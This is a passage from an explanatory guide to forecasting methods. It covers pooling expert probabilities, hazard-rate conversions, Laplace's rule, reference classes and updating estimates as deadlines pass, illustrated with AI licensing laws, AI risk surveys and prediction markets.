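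In his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski examined how much these steps matter. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This type of curve has two adjustable parameters, enough to match two answers exactly but usually not three, so it can misstate what the person said. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

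Errors like this arose because analysts fitted the curve by minimising the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. Like the Brier score, this method gives little weight to large changes in belief near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried a penalty based on the logarithmic score, which avoided the worst of these errors. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, using proprietary software he had developed.

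Neither change affected the pooled result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The rule for combining people's curves had a much larger effect.

### Pooling rules

Groups can settle on a single number by talking until they agree, or an analyst can combine their separate numbers with a formula. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes both approaches. The simplest formulas are the mean and the median of the probabilities. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which uses the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) instead of the probability *p*. The analyst multiplies the *n* forecasters' odds together and takes the *n*th root:

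$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

If two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%, their odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The product of the odds is about 0.00112, and its square root, the geometric mean, is about 0.0335. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%. If the lower forecast were 0.1%, the ordinary mean would barely change, but the probability from the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.0%. The table shows these two pairs, which are Adamczewski's examples, and the two rounds of estimates from the five invented experts.

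| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% (first round) | 14.4% | 10% | 9.7% |
| 4%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 16% (second round) | 10% | 10% | 8.9% |

The difference between 1% and 0.1% is a factor of ten, and the mean almost ignores it. That is a mistake if the forecaster who said 0.1% has good evidence. If she is merely overconfident, the geometric mean of odds gives her too much influence. The choice of formula therefore depends on how far the analyst trusts extreme answers. (All three formulas treat forecasters equally. Roger Cooke's method instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.)

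The geometric mean of odds doesn't work with the AI Impacts data. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%. Because the method multiplies everyone's odds together, a single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, and a single 100% makes it 100%, unless the group contains both, in which case the result is undefined. Adamczewski found that such values affected nearly every year he might have wanted to pool.

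An analyst can get round this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for example by raising every answer below 1% to 1%, but the result then depends largely on the replacement value. If one forecaster says 0% and another says 10%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 3.2%, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 1.0%. The survey provides no basis for choosing between them. Adamczewski also found that the ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as the geometric mean of odds with every answer limited to between about 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme, because the survey asked people for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

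He chose the median for his own headline figures, though with very low confidence that it was an improvement. The median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, because a minority with unusual views moves the mean but hardly affects the median. For example, most respondents thought the automation of all occupations by 2040 was very unlikely, but a few thought it probable, which raised the mean well above the median.

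For 2080 and 2100, the answers on occupations formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Their mean can be close to 50%, which hardly anyone in the survey forecast, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their minds. No single number describes such a group well, so Adamczewski recommends publishing the spread of answers too. On his combined measure of tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% by 2048. The usual 95% confidence interval around the mean is much narrower because it measures how precisely a large sample estimates the mean, not how much people disagree.

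Analysts can also pool dates instead of probabilities. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that an event will happen around 2030, and another is nearly certain it will happen around 2050. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives about a 50% chance by 2040, with most of the probability concentrated around 2030 and 2050. Averaging their dates gives a confident forecast of 2040, a year both experts think unlikely. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that the two methods give forecasts with the same mean, but that averaging dates (or any other quantity) always gives a narrower one. The narrower forecast can be better, and the paper's evidence for this comes from professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth.

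Averaging dates fails for the AI Impacts survey because some respondents gave enormous numbers of years. On the question about all tasks, the median date for a 90% chance was 50 years away, but the mean was about 457,000 years away. Taking the median of the dates avoids this problem and gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities.

### Forecasters who share errors

Pooling works best when forecasters make different mistakes, since an estimate that is too high can then offset one that is too low. Correlation between forecasters reduces this benefit. It is a separate matter from correlation between events: any link between a major incident and a licensing law would exist even if nobody had forecast either of them. Forecasters are correlated if, say, they have all read the same mistaken report that Congress is about to pass the law. Recruiting people who use other sources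 would help with the mistaken report but would do nothing to the link between the incident and the law. (Pooling can itself make events look dependent in the combined forecast, which matters for models that cover several events at once.)

Language models may make similar errors because companies train them on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this with 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all now several generations old. The models' errors, measured as probability minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models. Some of the models may have seen the answers during training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and found a correlation of 0.78.

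If forecasters make errors of similar size, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* of them leaves this fraction of the error variance of a single forecaster:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For three independent forecasters, the fraction is 33%. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 85%, and adding more similar models could never bring it below 77%. Spiro's scores and correlations imply that the average of the three models would have a Brier score of about 0.150. That is slightly better than the best single model, Claude Sonnet, which scored 0.161, but much worse than the human forecasters in the Metaculus community, who scored 0.084.

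Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation of 0.77 between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Both models in a pair face the same outcomes, and that alone makes their errors similar. If two forecasters independently picked every probability at random between 0% and 100%, on questions that resolve "yes" half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, because both would tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which he takes from earlier research. That comparison is informative only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way on similar questions. A fairer test would be to calculate the correlation in the same way for human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

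All three models overestimated how often events would happen, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. The average overestimate was 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude Sonnet and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points, because all three err in the same direction. An analyst could measure a bias like this on resolved questions and correct for it, but the correction might not carry over to newer models or to questions about AI policy. Until someone tests whether it does, agreement among several language models should count for little more than one model's forecast.

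People who consult these models could pick up the same errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards what eventually happened, and this accounted for most of the shift. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. An organiser who wants independent estimates should ask panellists which models they consulted, because five experts who all put the question to the same chatbot before writing down their private estimates may provide much less information than five who worked independently.

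## How does a chance per year become a chance by a date?

Forecasters often estimate a probability per year, such as the 10% for each event in the three-event example, but most decisions depend on a longer period. A company deciding whether to prepare for a licensing law needs the probability that the law passes by the end of 2029. Tripling the annual 10% overstates that probability.

The calculation starts with the chance that nothing happens. The law has a 90% chance of not passing in 2027. If it doesn't pass, it has a 90% chance of not passing in 2028 either, and then the same again in 2029. The chance of three quiet years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the chance of a law by the end of 2029 is 27.1%. If the hazard rates for successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the cumulative probability after *n* years is

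$$P = 1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

and with the same rate *h* every year this becomes

$$P = 1-(1-h)^n$$

Adding the annual rates overstates the chance because each rate applies only if the law has not already passed. At the start of 2027, the chance that the law passes in 2028 is 10% of the remaining 90%, or 9%, and the chance that it passes in 2029 is 8.1%. Adding these to the 10% for 2027 gives the correct total, 27.1%. The error is tiny for rare events over short windows. At 1% per year for three years, adding gives 3% instead of 2.97%. But at 10% per year for ten years, adding gives 100% when the correct answer is 65%.

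An analyst who starts with a cumulative probability can reverse the formula to get the constant annual rate behind it:

$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

This turns 27.1% over three years back into 10%. Dividing by three would give 9%.

Events don't wait for the end of a year, so many models use a continuous hazard λ instead, which acts at every moment. Over *t* years,

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{t}$$

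*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models the loss of human control over AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 per month. After a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability that the event has happened is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Continuous hazards can be added together even when they change from month to month, which makes longer calculations easier. They differ slightly from annual probabilities. A 10% chance per year corresponds to a hazard of 0.105 per year, so someone who put 0.10 into the continuous formula would get 25.9% over three years instead of 27.1%.

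### Rates that change during the window

The yearly chance of a law might rise as Congress becomes more familiar with AI, or fall if interest fades. Here are three possible paths for the hazard rate, with the cumulative probability at the end of each year.

| Hazard rate in 2027, 2028, 2029 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |
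| 5%, 10%, 15% | 5% | 14.5% | 27.3% |
| 15%, 10%, 5% | 15% | 23.5% | 27.3% |

The three paths give almost the same chance by the end of 2029, but the first-year chance is three times as high on the falling path as on the rising one. Readers can therefore infer very little about 2027 from a forecast for the end of 2029 unless the forecaster also describes the path.

A law is more likely to pass at some points in the legislative calendar than at others. In the US, bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and their supporters have to start again. The window from 2027 to 2029 covers one whole Congress, which ends in early January 2029, and the first year of the next. Suppose that the entire 10% chance for 2028 falls in November and December, after the election, when departing members have a last opportunity to pass bills. The chance of a law by the end of October 2028 is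 then still the 10% from 2027, whereas with a constant rate it would be 17.6%.

Elections can raise or lower the rate. Legislators may avoid a divisive bill before a vote, or hurry one through because they expect to lose their majority, and a new government may have different plans. Summits affect international agreements more simply. If governments would sign an agreement only at an annual summit in November, with a 10% chance each time, and two summits fall before the end of October 2029, the chance of an agreement by then is 19%. Moving the deadline by a month, to include a third summit, raises the chance to 27.1%.

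*Decay Functions*, a post about building a forecasting bot, gives the US debt ceiling as an extreme case, because each side gains from holding out until the last moment. In its illustrative figures, 10% of the total probability of a deal falls in the first eleven months and 55% on the last day. If the overall chance of a deal is 70%, the chance of one in the first eleven months is 7%. If there is still no deal when the last day begins, the chance of one that day is 56%. The post has the bot assume a constant rate unless a question clearly has this kind of structure. That default is reasonable for the major incident, which has no scheduled date, but harder to defend for a law or a treaty.

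An event can also become possible only when a new legal power takes effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about government restrictions on AI releases, forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which were due to take effect that August. Until then, the hazard from that route was zero, whatever regulators thought of the models.

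For some AI events, calendar time may be the wrong measure of exposure to risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up every month, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model, which comes with each advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state hazard is 0.005 per month and each new generation of models adds a step hazard of 0.05. If developers release four generations in two years, the cumulative hazard is 0.32 and the probability of a catastrophe is 27%. If they take four years instead, the probability is only 20% after two years, but 36% by the time the fourth generation arrives. This ignores any safety research done in the extra time. According to the paper, such research should lower later hazards, but nobody has measured by how much. An annual rate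 for such an event therefore also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise measures hazard against capability. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, and places three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of the rise in capability. The chance of catastrophe is then 29% in the first half and 65% in the second, if none occurs in the first. The paper acknowledges that these are modelling assumptions, but they show how badly an average rate could mislead someone planning around the next few models.

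### Estimating a rate from few precedents

So far this section has assumed its annual rates. They usually come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the event to suggest how often it happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, instructs its forecasting agent to turn historical counts into a probability with a formula. If *k* events happened in the past *n* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−kt/n). One event in ten years gives 25.9% for the next three. But most AI events have no precedents, and when *k* is zero, the formula gives 0% for every window, which would be an absurd forecast for a licensing law.

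Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It treats the annual chance *p* as constant but unknown, and initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n* for a given *p*. Averaged over all values of *p*, it is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Likewise, the chance of *n* + *t* quiet years is 1/(*n* + *t* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *t* years are quiet after *n* quiet ones, so the chance of an event in those *t* years is

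$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+t+1} = \frac{t}{n+t+1}$$

Suppose a forecaster starts counting in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and no US licensing law passes before the end of 2026. After these four quiet years, the chance of a law in 2027 is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the chance by the end of 2029 is 3/8, or 37.5%. (If there are precedents, the rule gives a next-year chance of (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *S* events in *n* years.)

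The chance per year starts at 1/6 and falls with each further quiet year, to 1/7 for 2028 and 1/8 for 2029. The chance of three quiet years is therefore 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 5/8, so the chance of at least one event is 3/8, or 37.5%. The constant-rate formula gives 1 − (5/6)³ = 42%, which is too high because it keeps the rate at 1/6 for all three years.

A statistical bot on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site uses the same fixed-rate shortcut but counts in days instead of years. After four years without a law, it would give a 53% chance of one in the next three years. Updating the rate correctly gives 43% when counting in days and 37.5% when counting in years, so both the fixed rate and the change of unit raise the bot's estimate.

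Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain why the rule's estimate depends on the length of time counted as one trial. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a one-third chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other counts ten annual trials and gives 48% for the same period. The rule assumes an even chance of an event in the first trial, whatever its length, so shorter trials imply a higher rate of events before any data are considered.

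They propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

$$1-\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

For four years without a law, this gives 20% for the next year and 43% for the next three. The second figure is close to the mistaken 42% only by coincidence, because this formula still lowers the rate after each year without a law. The figure is higher than 3/8 because the formula starts from different assumptions. The added 1 in the exponent acts as an imaginary past event, which keeps the forecast above zero but also makes very low rates seem unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is therefore a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

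### Start dates and reference classes

The choice of unit matters much less than the choice of record. The next table applies Laplace's rule with annual trials to four possible records for the licensing law. For the last record, we suppose that four other countries also went from 2023 to 2026 without such a law, and we count each year in each country as a separate trial.

| Record | Quiet years | Chance of a US law in 2027 | Chance by end of 2029 |
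|---|---|---|---|
| US since the start of 2023 | 4 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| US since the start of 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 10 | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| US since the start of 1957, just after the founding of AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Five countries since the start of 2023 | 20 | 4.5% | 12.5% |

The three-year chance varies by a factor of nine depending only on the year the count starts. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests starting when the event became significantly more likely. That rules out 1957, because there were no frontier models to license then, but it doesn't settle the choice between 2017 and 2023. For such cases, the post recommends averaging the results from several plausible dates, which gives 29% for these two.

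Twenty quiet years spread over the five countries are also weaker evidence than twenty independent years, because governments copy each other and react to the same incidents. A broader class, such as laws that license any new technology, would have more precedents, but an analyst would have to decide how closely pharmaceuticals or nuclear power resemble AI.

The start date also affects estimates from real data. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between 2022 and 2030. They got 52% using only the date of the latest such earthquake, 62% using the last three, which came close together, and 56% using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906. When they start a record at the first known earthquake, they leave that earthquake out of the count, because a record that starts there is certain to include it. An analyst who starts a record of AI incidents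 at the first famous one should do the same.

For events without precedents, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the more basic objection that the rule gives a 50% chance of an event in the first year, before there is any record. The rule would have given an even chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year in which the post counts two countries with nuclear weapons. People usually know enough to start far lower. If the first-year chance is 1/*M*, the chance after *n* years without the event is 1/(*n* + *M*), and Laplace's rule is the case where *M* is 2. Someone who considered 5% reasonable for a licensing law in 2023 would use *M* = 20. After four years without a law, that gives 4.2% for 2027 and 11.5% by the end of 2029, less than a third of the figure from Laplace's rule, because four years of data are too few to outweigh the starting assumption.

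A commenter on the post points out an error in the other direction. The rule assumes a constant annual chance, but better technology may make an event more likely every year. If so, a run of years without the event is less reassuring than the rule implies. For the licensing law, it's better to use these formulas to find a plausible range than a single estimate. The example's 27.1% is well inside that range, but so are many other figures.

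### What uncertainty about the rate does

A forecaster may say 10% because she is sure of the rate, or because she can't decide between a low rate and a high one. Suppose she gives even odds to two possibilities. Either Congress is unreceptive and the law has a 2% chance every year, or Congress is receptive and the chance is 18%. The average is 10%, so she agrees about next year with someone who is certain of 10%. They disagree about the next ten years:

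| | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| Always 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| Always 18% | 18% | 44.9% | 86.3% |
| Even odds of 2% or 18% | 10% | 25.4% | 52.3% |

The uncertain forecast is lower because the cumulative probability can't exceed 100%. Raising the annual rate from 10% to 18% adds 21 points to the ten-year chance, while lowering it to 2% subtracts 47. At 18% per year, a law has often passed well before the ten years end, and the higher rate in the remaining years then adds nothing.

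Working year by year gives the same result. If 2027 passes without a law, it becomes slightly more likely that Congress is unreceptive, and the forecaster's chance for 2028 falls from 10% to 9.3%. After nine years without a law, it is down to 4.7%. Laplace's rule lowers its rate for the same reason. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example in which tumours have an average 2% chance per year of turning malignant, but half the patients have a rate of 1% and half have 3%. Each year without malignancy makes it more likely that a patient is in the low-risk half, even though the tumour itself hasn't changed. The effect is small because the two rates are close: the chance of going twenty years without malignancy is 68%, compared with 67% if everyone's rate is 2%.

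Uncertainty about the yearly rate matters much more when it is wider and the window is longer. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticises people who take experts' estimates for the next year and compound them over a century. A fixed 5% chance of war per year gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a hundred years, while a model that also starts at 5% but lowers its estimate after each year without war gives 17%. With inputs the post describes as more realistic, the chance of war within the century is 76% if the rate is fixed and 57% if it is uncertain.

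The average rate can fall even when every possible rate is rising. *Asymptotic behavior of a general class of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2006) describes how this happens in populations whose weakest members fail first, leaving the sturdier ones behind. A forecaster might believe that AI progress makes a major incident more likely every year, and still lower her estimate after a long period without one because she has learned that the danger was smaller than she feared.

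For the three-year window, the adjustment from 27.1% to 25.4% is smaller than most other sources of error. It matters more when someone converts a long-range forecast into an annual rate. A 52.3% chance over ten years corresponds to a constant 7.1% per year, but the forecaster with the even split gives a 10% chance for the first year. A constant rate derived from a long-range forecast can therefore understate the risk in the early years.

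### Rates behind the published forecasts

Many published forecasts give probabilities for two or three dates. The annual rate between a pair of dates comes from the chance that the event happens by the later date if it has not happened by the earlier one:

$$h = 1-\left(\frac{1-P_{\text{later}}}{1-P_{\text{earlier}}}\right)^{1/\text{years between}}$$

The 2022 persuasion tournament asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecasts of 30 domain experts were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050, the chance of no catastrophe therefore falls from 99.65% to 95%, a ratio of 0.953. The twentieth root of that ratio is 0.9976, so the chance of catastrophe is about 0.24% per year. The table gives annual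 rates for the other periods and groups, with the first period starting on 31 October 2022, when forecasters stopped updating. The top scorers are the 20% of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts.

| Group | Median by 2030, 2050, 2100 | Annual rate to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts (30) | 0.35%, 5%, 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
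| Top-scoring experts (5) | 0.03%, 0.5%, 3% | 0.004% | 0.024% | 0.051% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | 0.001%, 0.46%, 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.023% | 0.028% |

The experts' rate rises almost sixfold after 2030 and then falls by about a third after 2050. Spreading their 12% evenly over the whole period would give 1.3% by 2030, nearly four times their own estimate for that date.

The later fall could mean that experts expect the danger to peak while advanced AI is new. It could also come from uncertainty about the rate, since a world that reaches 2050 unharmed is more likely to be a safe one. But the fall may not be real, because the rate rises after 2050 among the top scorers in both groups. The five experts are too few to establish a pattern, though the difference is a good reason not to build a theory on the full group's fall.

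For a catastrophe of the same size, the median expert in the 2026 LEAP survey gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. That implies about 0.22% per year until the end of 2030, 0.21% for the next twenty years and 0.11% after that. Unlike in the tournament, the annual rate does not rise after 2030. The tournament's low early rate may have reflected doubt that AI would be powerful enough by 2030, but the two surveys also had different participants and took place almost four years apart.

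The LEAP experts put the chance of the smaller harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by the end of 2050 at 62%. Over the 24.6 years from the survey's close in June 2026, that is equivalent to a constant 3.9% chance per year. The superforecasters' 70% is equivalent to 4.8% per year, and the 35% from members of the public to 1.7%.

LEAP also asked when the event would happen if it happens at all. On that condition, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If both dates mean the end of the year, the implied rates are 3.0% per year to 2031, 4.9% from 2032 to 2035, and 3.9% from 2036 to 2050. The constant rate also gives 31% by 2035, but it gives 20% by 2031, so it overstates the risk in the first few years.

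The wording of a date can change the result as much as the forecasts do. For example, the LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of a government restriction on an AI release by 2028. That implies a rate of 11% per year if "by 2028" means the end of that year, or 17% if it means the beginning.

### Group medians

All these rates come from group medians, and the median at one date may belong to a different person from the median at another. Consider three invented experts:

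| | By 2030 | By 2050 | Chance from 2031 to 2050, if nothing happens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| Expert B | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| Expert C | 20% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Group median | 10% | 22% | 13% |

The medians imply a 13% chance for the later period, but none of the three experts believes anything close to that. Expert A expects most of the danger after 2030, and the other two expect very little then. The LEAP calculation has a further problem because it multiplies the median chance that the event happens by the median answer on timing, and these two medians could also come from different people.

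Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed enough for this to matter. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of 2030 at 0.0001%, but the highest first-round answer was 21.9%, according to the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of debate, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

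An analyst can avoid the problem by converting each person's answers into annual rates and then taking the median of those rates. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the tournament's raw data, so anyone could use this method to check whether individual experts really expect the danger to decline after 2050.

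## How should an estimate change as the deadline nears and nothing has happened?

A cumulative probability goes out of date even when there is no news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 27.1% chance of a licensing law by the end of 2029, assuming a 10% chance in each year that begins without one. If 2027 ends without a law, two years remain, and her estimate should fall to 19%.

To see why, imagine 1,000 ways the three years could go. A law passes in 2027 in 100 of them, in 2028 in 90 and in 2029 in 81, which makes 271. A quiet 2027 rules out the first 100. Of the 900 that remain, 171 include a law, or 19%. If 2028 is quiet too, 81 of the remaining 810 include one, or 10%. If *F* is the cumulative probability that she gave for each date at the start, the general formula is

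$$P(\text{event by end} \mid \text{none so far}) = \frac{F(\text{end})-F(\text{now})}{1-F(\text{now})}$$

A forecaster has no reason to lower her estimate today just because it will fall if the law doesn't pass in 2027, since the law might pass. There is a 10% chance that it passes that year and her estimate rises to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and her estimate drops to 19%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 27.1%, the same as her estimate today.

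How fast the estimate should fall depends on the path of the hazard rate. These are the three paths from the previous section:

| Hazard rate in 2027, 2028, 2029 | Chance by end of 2029, at the start | After one quiet year | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 27.1% | 19% | 10% |
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 27.3% | 23.5% | 15% |
| 15%, 10%, 5% | 27.3% | 14.5% | 5% |

A forecaster who still says 27% after two quiet years is claiming that the chance for 2029 alone is 27%. That could be right, but she needs a reason for it. Anyone pooling forecasts of different ages also needs to adjust the older ones for the time that has passed. At the start of 2029, a 27.1% forecast entered two years earlier and never revised should count as about 10%.

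An estimate for a short window should fall much faster. On 10 October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). If the daily chance of a pause is constant and no pause happens, that estimate should fall to about 23% by the end of 20 October and just over 2% by the morning of the 31st.

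### Windows that move

The window for a question about a law "within three years" moves forward with the calendar. At the start of 2028 it covers 2028 to 2030, so a forecaster who is certain of a 10% annual rate should still say 27.1%. She can give the same answer every year without contradicting herself.

A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly rate should gradually lower her estimate for the next year as years pass without the event. If she starts out thinking the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, her estimate for the first year is 10%. Three years without the event have a 94% chance at the low rate and a 55% chance at the high one, so she should then put a 63% probability on the low rate. Her estimate for the fourth year is 0.63 × 2% + 0.37 × 18%, or 7.9%.

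| Question | Belief about the yearly rate | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law by the end of 2029 | Certain 10% | 27.1% | 19% | 10% |
| Law by the end of 2029 | Even odds of 2% or 18% | 25.4% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| Law within three years | Certain 10% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Law within three years | Even odds of 2% or 18% | 25.4% | 23.6% | 21.9% |

Most of the drop in the probability for the fixed date comes from the shorter window, and only a little from learning about Congress. The formula already accounts for both if the forecaster built her original curve from the uncertain rate, so she shouldn't lower her estimate again for the quiet years.

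### When a quiet period raises the chance

A bill can move closer to becoming law during a year in which no law passes. Suppose a licensing bill can't pass until a committee approves it, and the committee will vote in December 2027. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the committee approves the bill, and a 50% chance that the bill becomes law in 2028 if it does. She therefore gives a 10% chance of a law by the end of 2028, all of it in 2028. The absence of a law in 2027 doesn't change her estimate, because none could have passed that year. The committee's approval would raise her estimate to 50%, and its refusal would cut it to zero.

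A recent bill shows both effects. The DEATH BETS Act would stop federally registered prediction markets from offering contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or an individual's death. According to CoinGape's *US Senate Passes Bipartisan "Death Bets Act" Targeting Prediction Markets* (2026), two senators introduced it in March 2026 and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 19 November. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) calls it the first legislation on the industry to clear either chamber. A forecaster who looked only at the eight months without a law would have kept lowering her estimate, but the Senate vote was good reason to raise it. The House then had only until 3 January 2027, when that Congress ends, so each further week without a House vote should have lowered the estimate again.

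Stock market listings also follow a timetable. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported on 28 October 2026 that Anthropic had made its filing public that week and would probably list in November. Anthropic did list in November, and the quiet weeks after the filing were no reason to doubt that it would.

For a capability threshold, the equivalent of a committee vote is a measurement closer to the threshold. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that any AI model completed 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. No model had reached the survey's eight-hour threshold, but the remaining gap had shrunk from nearly two and a half doublings to less than one and a half, so forecasters should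 have raised their near-term estimates of reaching it.

### Whether and when

For an event that may never happen, it helps to estimate separately whether it will happen and when. If *π* is the chance that it happens at all before some distant date, and *G*(*t*) is the chance that it happens by date *t* given that it does happen, the cumulative probability is

$$F(t) = \pi \times G(t)$$

The same 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this form. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75%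 chance by 2065. (Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.)

Multiplying the experts' answers gives the overall chances, and the formula for elapsed time then gives the chance of agreement before 2100 if it hasn't come by each date:

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens at all | Overall chance | Chance before 2100, if not agreed by this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 75% |
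| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

In this survey, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, though it is easy to misread it as 50%. Assuming a constant rate between 2050 and 2065, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

Like the earlier calculation for the harm event, the 40% is approximate because it multiplies two group medians. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. A second gives 80% and 20%, and a third gives 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two numbers first gives chances of 86%, 16% and 20% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 20%. The error can go in either direction, and its size depends on whether the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest.

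### Deadline ladders

Prediction markets often separate whether an event will happen from when it will happen. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of $0.20 as a 20% chance. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, a set that *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls a deadline ladder.

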